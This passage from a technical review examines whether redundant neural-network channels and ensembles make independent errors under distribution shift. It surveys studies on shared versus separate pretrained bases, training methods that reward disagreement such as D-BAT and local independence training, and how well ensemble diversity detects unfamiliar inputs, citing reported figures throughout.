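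Redundant systems may well share a backbone, the large pretrained part of a network, because running it once takes less compute than running it for every channel. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured the drawback of sharing on medical images. They trained small heads on frozen image encoders to outline structures such as polyps and heart chambers, then correlated pairs of networks' scores to check whether both did well and badly on the same images.

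Heads on the same encoder that differed only in random seed had an average correlation between 0.96 and 0.99 on each of the five tasks. For encoders of the same general type with different pretraining, the average was between 0.24 and 0.78. The two lowest of these values were on tasks whose test photographs of the retina came from a different source than the training photographs. Heads that differed only in seed were still highly correlated on those tasks (0.96 and 0.97). These results don't measure the effect of the shift itself, because there were only 95 test images and no matching in-distribution test.

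This is consistent with the success of random heads in the CLIP experiments, because agreement-on-the-line is not evidence of diversity. Random heads can make agreement a usable estimate of accuracy without making the channels independent.

Choi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoders reduced the gap between pairs of networks that started with the same encoder and pairs that did not. But fine-tuning could also make networks with different encoders more alike, and it did not consistently make groups of networks more independent.

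Many developers now fine-tune large models with adapters such as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Saxena and colleagues tested LoRA and two similar methods on GPT2. As with full fine-tuning, random heads worked, and different data orders or subsets did not. Two other studies measured the diversity of adapters without a distribution shift. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which predicts brain activity, adapters trained from 15 seeds changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93. Changing the backbone or the layer that reads out the prediction added more diversity. *POETS* (2026) reports that adapters differed steadily more from one another as their rank, which sets the number of trainable weights, rose from 16 to 256.

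Varying the training data more strongly may help under shift. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compared groups of LoRA networks that outline crops in farm images. Groups trained with altered copies of the images were more robust under shift and had better-calibrated uncertainty than groups that differed only in their path through training. These results measure the quality of each group's combined prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreement.

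### Channels with separate bases

A developer can avoid a shared base by repeating the pretraining with a new seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this 278 times with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They pretrained each network on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, fine-tuned it to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world, and tested it on combinations of cities from different parts.

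The networks had similar pretraining losses, and most did well on the ID version of the new task, with a median accuracy of 89%. Their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 data orders each. Results usually varied much less across data orders than across networks, so most of the useful randomness in this setting came from pretraining.

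Even so, 216 of the 278 networks fell in the lowest of four performance groups, so two networks picked at random would both come from that group about 60% of the time. Separate pretraining therefore gives a redundant system only a limited chance of including a channel that copes with the shift.

Yang and Park also tested whether fine-tuning can repair a gap in the base. They pretrained some networks on data that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, then fine-tuned them on those missing relations. None of the 25 runs generalised above the level of the lowest group. If a real base has such a gap, all channels built on it could inherit it.

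Evidence from larger language models supports the same conclusion. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied 25 reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found that their ID accuracies were similar. The shift came from using one reward model to pick the best of several answers, which favours answers that reward model overrates. Reward models that shared its pretraining seed also overrated the chosen answers, so comparing their scores would not have revealed all of the overrating. The paper concludes that groups of reward models that differ only in fine-tuning are not diverse enough.

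#### Different models in language and vision

Channels can also use bases from different developers, with different architectures and pretraining data. For language tasks, Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 bases, including models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families. The accuracies all lay on one line, and agreement followed nearly the same line, even for pairs with different bases. ALine-D's average error was 2.9% on SNLI and 3.6% on questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Saxena and colleagues had not expected a common line, and suspect that the pretraining texts were more alike than one would expect from their names.

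Vision models often behave differently. Earlier studies found that linear heads on bases such as CLIP and EfficientNet can have equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy but lose different amounts of accuracy after a shift. No single line relates ID accuracy to shifted accuracy for all of them, and agreement between them is not a safe basis for estimating accuracy. This can be an advantage for a comparator, because channels with unequal accuracy have to disagree on some inputs. An engineer would notice the shift but could not tell from the disagreement how accurate either channel still was.

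Using different base models reduces shared errors, but often only modestly. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, and the 17 models together provided about as much information as three independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared language models acting as judges that choose the better of two answers. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. To convert such figures into an effective number of independent judges, the study uses

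$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Two judges with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 count as about 1.45 judges, and two with a correlation of 0.24 as about 1.6.

Among the strongest models, coming from different developers did not clearly reduce the correlation of errors. On one benchmark, the error correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Developers therefore have to measure how much models' errors overlap instead of inferring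 it from the models' names. These studies use ordinary benchmarks rather than a controlled shift, so they do not establish how the correlations change on OOD data.

In Hossain and colleagues, the pairs with the least correlated errors combined a leading model with a much smaller open one, and their error correlation averaged 0.07. Such pairs have a drawback in a comparator because they disagree often even before any shift occurs. The leading models averaged 89% accuracy and the small ones 66%, so the pairs must disagree on at least 23% of inputs on average, mostly because the weaker model is wrong.

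## Does diversity that was trained in on purpose hold up after a shift?

When two channels differ only in their random seeds, chance determines whether they come to rely on different features. Developers can instead train the channels to differ, either by adding a term to the training loss or by giving each channel its own objective and dataset. A redundant system needs these channels both to disagree and to stay accurate on shifted data. Developers seldom know the shift in advance, so the best evidence comes from tests on a shift that was not used to create the diversity.

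### Rewarding different answers on the training data

The most direct approach gives all networks the same labelled examples and rewards them for answering differently. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied losses of this kind. One of them can be written as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(f_i(x), y) + \gamma J(x), \qquad J(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell(f_i(x), y) - \ell(\bar f(x), y)$$

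Here $f_i(x)$ is network $i$'s vector of class probabilities, $\bar f(x)$ is the average of these vectors over the $M$ networks, and $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$. The term $J$ measures diversity and is zero when all networks give the correct class the same probability. A negative $\gamma$ rewards diversity and a positive one penalises it.

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks each, with this loss and three similar ones. They compared each ensemble's accuracy on ordinary test data with that of an ensemble trained without the extra term:

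| Networks | Diversity | Accuracy fell | No clear change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rewarded | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Large | Rewarded | 61% | 28% | 10% |
| Small | Penalised | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Large | Penalised | 26% | 50% | 24% |

The reward helped small networks and usually harmed large ones, including the ResNet18 used in many of the studies above. On ImageNet, a strong reward ($\gamma = -0.9$) reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet18s from 71.5% to 70.2%.

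#### Why this disagreement costs accuracy

Large networks classify most inputs correctly and with high confidence. If two networks both give the correct class a probability of 99%, the loss of their combined prediction is 0.01. They can differ only if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 50%, $J$ rises from 0 to 0.06, but the combined loss rises to 0.29.

A reward that affected only the inputs a network would otherwise get wrong would avoid this harm, but training can't identify those inputs in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had increased diversity. Small networks make more errors and give fewer confident correct answers, so the reward can do less harm to them. If this explanation is right, the reward should also do little harm to large networks when they predict numbers, because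 one network's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. In that setting, 12 of 16 ensembles improved.

Such disagreement can be useless to a comparator even when it is frequent. Suppose two channels on a two-class task each err on 5% of inputs, including 2.5% on which both err, so they disagree on 5%. If training makes the second channel err on a further 3% that the first gets right, disagreement rises to 8% and the system stops more often. The silent failure rate is still 2.5%, because the system catches none of the errors it used to miss.

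The loss encourages this. With $\gamma = -0.9$, it equals one tenth of the networks' average loss plus nine tenths of the loss of their combined prediction. A network's errors then add little to the loss if the other networks offset them. This may suit a system that averages its networks, but not one that compares them.

Abe and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, which was not used in training. The accuracy of large-network ensembles again fell as the reward for diversity increased. They did not report disagreement on CIFAR-10.1, so it is unclear whether the extra diversity they measured on ordinary test data persisted under even this mild shift.

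Whether a reward or a penalty works better may also depend on the labels. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) tested both on tasks where human annotators disagree and found the better choice depended on how the annotators disagreed. It did not test either under distribution shift.

#### No reward where there are no data

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) also object, in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, that a loss comparing the networks' answers on training examples does nothing to make them differ on other inputs. They found that ensembles trained this way often do poorly even under mild distribution shift.

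One experiment used two-dimensional points with wide gaps in the data, so two classifiers could agree on every training example and disagree everywhere in the gaps. Two networks were trained with negative correlation learning, which penalises networks for making similar predictions on the training data. Both learned the same boundary when the penalty was weak, and one fell to random guessing when it was strong. A narrow range of penalties in between was needed to get two accurate but different networks, and even these differed only within the region of the training data.

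The same sensitivity appeared when Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from 1,000 patient visits. Below a narrow range of penalties, pairs of networks were no more diverse than pairs with different random starts. Above that range, one network predicted death for every patient and the other predicted survival, so the pair disagrees on every input before and after any shift.

### Making networks extrapolate differently

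Ross and colleagues propose a loss that compares how the networks' scores change around each training example, instead of the scores themselves. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Their method, local independence training, pushes the gradients of different networks towards right angles by minimising

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid f_m(x))\right] + \lambda \sum_{l \neq m} \mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\big(\nabla f_m(x), \nabla f_l(x)\big)\right]$$

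The first term makes each network accurate. The second is zero when a change that most affects one network's score leaves the other's unchanged. Both networks can meet this condition while giving the same confident answer on a training example, so it does not inherently conflict with accuracy.

The penalty is closely related to the similarity score ρ from the Gaussian theory. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the cosine between two gradients equals ρ if the noise has the same size in every direction. This no longer holds when the noise is uneven. Ross and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for data such as images, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

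The test under shift used five standard tabular datasets, with small networks trained on the half of the points closest to the centre of the data and tested on the outer half. The first number in each cell is the AUC, the probability that the ensemble ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the second is the average correlation between the networks' errors. Amended cross-entropy is another loss that rewards different predictions on training data.

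| Dataset | Random starts | Negative correlation | Amended cross-entropy | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92, 0.9 | 0.94, 0.6 | 0.92, 0.9 | 0.96, 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87, 1.0 | 0.90, 0.8 | 0.90, 0.3 | 0.96, 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81, 1.0 | 0.78, 0.5 | 0.77, 0.6 | 0.81, 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83, 1.0 | 0.81, 0.5 | 0.72, 0.5 | 0.84, 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86, 1.0 | 0.86, 0.9 | 0.86, 1.0 | 0.87, 0.4 |

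Local independence training had the lowest error correlation, or tied for the lowest, on every dataset and never did worse on AUC than random starts. The two losses based on training predictions often reduced the correlation too, but they also reduced AUC on Sonar and SPECTF. Their effect was also erratic; on those two datasets, the error correlation under negative correlation learning had a standard deviation of at least 0.5 between runs, compared with 0.1 for local independence.

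Ross and colleagues also ran the same methods with random splits, where training and test points come from the same distribution. The error correlations for local independence training were 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, in the order of the table. None was lower than under the shift, so the networks' errors were at least as diverse on the distant points. However, Ross and colleagues trained separate networks for the random splits instead of testing the same networks in both settings. They also used labelled points from the outer half to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of networks, so the shift was not entirely unseen.

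The benefit depends on how much the training data allow networks to differ while remaining accurate. With only 1,000 patient visits for training, the intensive-care ensemble trained for local independence reached an AUC of 0.711 and an error correlation of 0.1, compared with 0.684 and 0.8 for random starts. With more than a million visits, both methods had an AUC of 0.750, and the error correlation under local independence training rose to 0.8.

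*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) presents a method for control systems that also tries to create differences outside the training data. It places artificial "repulsive locations" near the edge of the training data and penalises each network $f_i$ there for being close to a reference network $g$, using the term $\exp(-\lVert f_i(x) - g(x)\rVert^2 / 2\delta^2)$. The aim is for disagreement at the edge to spread into the region beyond it.

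### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled data

Developers who have unlabelled images from outside the training distribution can ask for disagreement there directly. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. They first train one network in the ordinary way. They then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. With two classes, the second network minimises its ordinary training loss plus $\alpha$ times the sum, over the unlabelled inputs, of

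$$A(x) = -\log\left(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\right)$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that network 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The critic of Rosenfeld and Garg is trained with the same aim, but there it serves only to bound the first network's error, whereas here the second network becomes a channel.

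#### A toy case with two features

Suppose that in the training pictures of traffic lights, a red light is always at the top and a green one always at the bottom. Colour and position then predict the label equally well. Network 1 has learned colour, and the unlabelled data consist of unusual lights in which the two features conflict:

| Light | Found in | Answer from colour | Answer from position |
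|---|---|---|---|
| Red, top | Training data, labelled "stop" | Stop | Stop |
| Green, bottom | Training data, labelled "go" | Go | Go |
| Red, bottom | Unlabelled data | Stop | Go |
| Green, top | Unlabelled data | Go | Stop |

Network 2 can fit the training labels using either colour or position, but its penalty is much lower if it uses position. If network 2 also uses colour and both networks are 99% sure, the bracket is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 and the penalty is 3.92 for each unusual light. If network 2 uses position, the bracket is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 and the penalty is only 0.02. Training therefore pushes network 2 towards position. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this result for any two features that are equally predictive in training, if the unlabelled data contain the conflicting combinations.

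The resulting pair handles a later shift well if the shift makes one feature unreliable. For example, if a tinted lens makes half the red lights look green, network 1 gets them wrong, network 2 gets them right, and a comparator detects every one of these errors. But the two networks agree whenever colour and position indicate the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Both would misclassify a red shop sign high above the road, and the penalty doesn't prevent this because it only makes the networks disagree where the two features conflict.

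#### Which unlabelled data to use

The toy case works because every unlabelled light has conflicting features. Real unlabelled data would also contain ordinary lights, and the penalty would push the networks to disagree on those too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simplified case in which the misleading feature is right on half of the unlabelled inputs. The second network then becomes the exact opposite of the first and contradicts the training labels, whatever the value of $\alpha$. DivDis, a related method, makes the networks' answers statistically independent on the unlabelled data. In the same analysis, its sequential version finds the correct second network only when the misleading feature is right on half of those inputs.

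Experiments by Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that D-BAT is less fragile in practice. In their M/F-Dominoes dataset, each picture combines a digit (0 or 1) with a coat or a dress, and both halves predict the label in training. In the test pictures, the digit is random, so it still matches the clothing about half the time. D-BAT worked well with unlabelled pictures like these.

The table compares an ordinary network with the better of two D-BAT networks. M/C-Dominoes uses cars and trucks instead of clothing. Office-Home contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles.

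| Dataset | Ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/F-Dominoes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| M/C-Dominoes | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue, new hospital) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% or 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

(Office-Home has two baselines because Pagliardini and colleagues ran its two comparisons separately.)

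The last column is closest to real use, and the gains there are smaller or absent. It is still only a partial test of an unseen shift. For M/C-Dominoes, the unlabelled pictures show frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, but they too pair each picture with a random digit, so the developers already knew which feature would become unreliable. For Camelyon17, the unlabelled images came from one new hospital and the test images from another. This test is more realistic but still involves the same kind of change. Pagliardini and colleagues also picked the better network with labelled data from outside the training distribution.

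They do not report how often the two networks disagreed on the test data, but the accuracies set a minimum. On M/C-Dominoes, networks with accuracies of 50% and 73.3% must disagree on at least 23% of pictures. With unlabelled data from elsewhere, the minimum is only 8%.

In another experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Most of the networks' combined predictions had a top probability below 0.7, whereas those of ordinary ensembles often exceeded 0.9. This suggests that the learned disagreement carried over to unfamiliar objects, at least in photographs of the same size and style. In-distribution accuracy fell from 92% to 91.2%.

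Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method can create a new shortcut. If the second network can easily tell the unlabelled data from the training data, it can disagree with the first on the unlabelled data without learning any new feature for the task. Large networks do this more easily. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from one millionth to 1. If the unlabelled data are close to the training data and the first network is right about them, too large an $\alpha$ forces the second network to be wrong.

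#### Disagreement on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, do without unlabelled data. They apply a multi-class version of the D-BAT penalty to the training images themselves, and weight each image by the ensemble's current loss on it:

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{\lambda}{N M (M-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m<l} \alpha_n\, A_{ml}(x_n)$$

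Here $N$ is the number of images, $A_{ml}$ is the penalty for agreement between networks $m$ and $l$, and the weight $\alpha_n$ is large for images that are hard for the ensemble. Rubinstein and colleagues scale all these weights down early in training, when a high loss is weak evidence that an image is hard. To save computing time, they compare only one random pair of networks at each step and train only the last two layers on top of a shared, frozen network.

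The score is the number of different answers that five networks trained on ImageNet gave to each image, so 1 means all five agreed and 5 means no two did. OpenImages here is a set of photographs whose classes do not occur in ImageNet. The D-BAT networks had been trained to disagree on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings.

| Ensemble of five | ImageNet accuracy | Different answers on ImageNet | Different answers on OpenImages |
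|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| D-BAT penalty on ImageNet-R | 85.2% | 1.11 | 1.91 |
| Penalty on hard training images | 82.9% | 1.36 | 4.11 |

The last row shows the clearest success for trained disagreement on a new kind of data. The networks mostly agree on familiar classes and mostly disagree on unfamiliar ones, where every answer is wrong. Training them to disagree lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The loss did not use the unfamiliar photographs, but Rubinstein and colleagues chose this version because it was good at detecting them and a similar set, so a developer without such data might choose a worse one.

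The results for corrupted images are much less encouraging. Under mild corruption, the D-BAT networks gave 1.04 different answers on average, slightly fewer than the ordinary ensemble's 1.09, so the disagreement learned on artistic renderings did not carry over to this shift. The test did not fully replicate D-BAT, because Rubinstein and colleagues trained all the networks at once on a frozen base, while Pagliardini and colleagues recommend training them one after another. The version of the new method that best detected corruption gave 5.00 different answers on both corrupted and clean images, and its accuracy on clean images was 1.0%, so a comparator using those networks would stop at practically every input.

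Accuracy after a shift improved more clearly. On ImageNet-R, five networks trained with the new method reached a combined accuracy of 48.7%, against 46.5% for ordinary networks with varied training settings. The D-BAT networks reached 45.2%, even though they had learned to disagree on ImageNet-R. With a frozen ResNet18 as the base, however, the new method and an ordinary ensemble both reached 20.8% on the same images.

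Two papers study ensembles that save resources by sharing most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a method that gives each member only small changes to a common network. In a test with handwritten digits, the four members almost never disagreed on ID, shifted or OOD data, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially on all three. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) presents a method intended to prevent such uniformity in networks for satellite and aerial images. The method blurs each training image with 30% probability, trains all heads to classify the clean images correctly, and rewards them for differing on the blurred ones. Like the use of hard images, this needs no outside data. It also teaches the heads to disagree about blurred images that they might otherwise have classified correctly,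 so it may raise some unnecessary alarms.

### Different objectives and datasets

Developers can also create diversity without rewarding disagreement, by training each channel differently. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image models with an ordinary ResNet-50. Their main analysis used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not explain the results. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly.

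The table's last column can be calculated from the other figures and the ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.5%. Before fine-tuning, SimCLR learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures.

| Second network | What differs from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 19% |
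| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 10.8% | 19% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 18% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and dataset | 16.9% | 15% |
| ALIGN, without ImageNet training | Objective and dataset | 23.0% | 13% |

Changing the objective alone made the models' errors differ no more than changing the architecture did. Changing both the objective and the dataset made them differ much more. This fits the warning in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that different architectures trained on the same data are likely to make correlated errors. Even the ResNet-50 and ALIGN were both wrong on 13% of images, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent.

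This diversity did not lower the networks' individual accuracy, unlike the rewards that Abe and colleagues tested. Averaging the ResNet-50 with ALIGN gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s. The networks had partly specialised, with CLIP-S better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 better on animals and other natural subjects. How much such a pair disagrees in use may therefore depend on the kinds of object in the images.

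Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the overlap of errors only on ImageNet, so their figures don't show whether it grows after a shift. Abe and colleagues drew more than 1,000 mixed-architecture ensembles from 31 CIFAR-10 architectures and 92 ImageNet architectures, and tested them on CINIC-10 and on corrupted ImageNet images. Among ensembles whose networks had the same average loss, mixed ones were generally more diverse than single-architecture ones on both the original and the shifted data. Nobody had designed these networks around either shift, so this is fairly direct evidence that differences in design persist.

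The advantage shrank as the networks improved. The ensembles that performed best on shifted data consisted of the strongest networks, which gave nearly the same predictions. Giving up diversity for accuracy is worthwhile for an averaged prediction, but a comparator loses more from it because the networks increasingly share the errors that remain.

Language models from different developers also differ in both training data and methods, and recent studies find that the overlap of their errors varies widely between tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they got right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.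 Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Neither study measured the same models before and after a controlled shift.

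## Does disagreement reveal more than a single network's own uncertainty?

Comparing networks is worthwhile only if it reveals something that one network could not reveal alone. A single classifier already gives a rough warning when it assigns no class a high probability. But its probabilities can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which is the usual argument for an ensemble. The training data push all the networks towards the same answers near the training examples but constrain them much less elsewhere, so their answers should differ more on inputs far from the data. Researchers have mostly demonstrated this on simple problems with few dimensions, and tests on photographs give more complicated results.

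### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$, and $\bar p_k$ the average of these probabilities over all $M$ networks. One measure of the uncertainty in a set of probabilities $p$ is

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from $p$ differ, and it is zero when one class has all the probability.

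For each class, the variance between the networks is the average of their squared probabilities minus the square of their average probability. Adding up the variances over all classes gives the ensemble's diversity:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk}^2 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$$

The first term equals one minus the average uncertainty of the single networks, and the second equals one minus the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Therefore

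$$U(\bar p) = V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)$$

The ensemble's uncertainty is its diversity plus the average uncertainty of its networks. The same split works with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, in place of $U$. The diversity term is then the mutual information,

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

which measures how far the networks' probabilities lie from their average.

Suppose two networks classify pictures as cats or dogs. On a blurred photograph, both give "cat" a probability of 50%. On a picture of an unfamiliar animal, one gives "cat" 99% and the other gives it 1%.

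| | Ensemble uncertainty | Average single-network uncertainty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph, quadratic measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar animal, quadratic measure | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Blurred photograph, entropy in bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar animal, entropy in bits | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged prediction is the same for both pictures. One network would have been enough to show the problem with the blurred photograph, but the problem with the unfamiliar animal appears only when the networks are compared. Researchers often call the diversity term epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) and the average single-network term aleatoric uncertainty (from noise in the data).

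Like the Hellinger distance, diversity in this sense depends on the networks' probabilities, not only on their answers. If one network gives "cat" 51% and the other gives it 49%, they choose different answers, but their diversity is only 0.0002.

### Shifts that keep the same classes

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) used this split to test whether diversity reveals anything about a shift beyond what the single networks' uncertainty already shows. They studied ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble had five networks of the same design that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The shifted images came from new test sets such as CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, and from corrupted versions of the originals, all with the same classes as the training data.

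Diversity was higher on the shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average single-network uncertainty, diversity was nearly the same on in-distribution and shifted images. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

Both findings can be true because a shift changes how many images are hard. Suppose clear images have a single-network uncertainty of 0.02 and a diversity of 0.01, and ambiguous ones have 0.40 and 0.10. If the share of ambiguous images rises from 10% to 40%, average diversity rises from 0.019 to 0.046. Average single-network uncertainty also rises, from 0.058 to 0.172, so the change would have been visible from one network's uncertainty too.

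The result also suggests a weakness in comparing channels. Networks often become overconfident after a shift, so they make more errors at the same level of confidence. If their diversity at that level does not also rise, most of the additional errors must be shared. This is an inference, since Abe and colleagues did not count shared errors.

#### What diversity measures instead

The variance form of diversity, $V$, is the improvement in Brier score that comes from averaging the networks' predictions. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. For every input, $V$ exactly equals the networks' average Brier score minus the score of their averaged prediction.

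Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with that from a single larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet18s and one much wider network had nearly identical Brier scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Both also improved on a single ResNet18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. This suggests that small networks disagree mainly where a larger network would do better.

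Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this for random features models, in which only the last layer is trained. They assume more features than training examples and no regularisation. The variance between such models then equals the expected squared difference between one of them and an infinitely wide model. This holds at every input, including inputs from shifted data.

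There is an exception when the random features are Gaussian. The variance is then also proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so the original intuition would be right. But Dern and colleagues found that the two quantities differed substantially with ReLU features, which are closer to those in real networks.

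If this carries over to deep networks, comparing channels that differ only in their random starts would expose errors that more capacity would fix, but not errors that a larger network would also make, such as those caused by a misleading cue in the training data.

### Shifts that bring new classes

When an input belongs to an unseen class, every answer is wrong, so recognising the shift is the same task as recognising the error. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this case with five ResNet-50s and 200 familiar ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar images came from nine datasets, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, surface textures, medical images and random noise.

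They set each score's threshold to classify 95% of the positive group correctly (true positives), then measured the share of the other group that was misclassified (false positives). A lower false positive rate is better. The energy score in the table uses a network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, and is high when all the raw outputs are low.

| Score | Networks used | False positives, mean of nine datasets | False positives, iNaturalist |
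|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (mutual information) | Five | 78.84% | 90.05% |
| Entropy of one network | One | 62.12% | 59.22% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | Five | 57.97% | 57.19% |
| Average of the networks' entropies | Five | 57.48% | 52.31% |
| Energy of one network | One | 47.71% | 46.18% |
| Average of the networks' energies | Five | 43.38% | 40.14% |

Diversity was a worse detector than a single network's entropy. Adding diversity to the average entropy, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, made little difference overall and made detection worse on iNaturalist. All the scores did poorly on unseen classes that resemble the familiar ones, with false positive rates above 80%.

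Averaging the energies of five networks gave the best result, but most of its advantage over one network's entropy comes from using energy instead of entropy. Adding the other four networks lowered the rate only from 47.71% to 43.38%. Xia and Bouganis explain this smaller gain by treating each network as a separate detector of unfamiliar images. The detectors miss different images, so averaging their scores cancels some mistakes. Differences between the networks still help, even though a score that measures them directly does poorly.

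#### Why uncertain networks have little room to disagree

Xia and Bouganis suggest that diversity failed as a signal of unfamiliar images because each network was already uncertain about most of them. Diversity is high only when networks are confident in different answers.

With two classes, the ensemble's quadratic uncertainty cannot exceed 0.5, so diversity cannot exceed 0.5 minus the average single-network uncertainty. If two networks each give their preferred class 99%, diversity can reach 0.48. At 90% the maximum is 0.32, and at 70% it is 0.08. With 200 classes the limit is much looser, because two uncertain networks could spread their probabilities over different classes. But networks trained on the same images presumably tend to be uncertain between the same few classes.

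ImageNet-O was the exception. Its images come from outside the familiar classes and were chosen because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. Diversity was the best detector on this dataset, probably because the networks were confident enough to disagree strongly. A redundant system most needs to compare answers on inputs like these, since a single network's uncertainty gives no warning. A system can use both signals, for instance by stopping when either channel is uncertain or when their answers differ.

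Neither signal helps if every network is confident in the same wrong answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is to be expected with unseen classes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of them. In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced very similar internal features for dogs and cats. Training more such networks does not push any of them to learn what distinguishes a dog, so Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles do not solve the problem. A familiar but ambiguous image can also make a classifier uncertain and trigger a false alarm.

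### Newer tests

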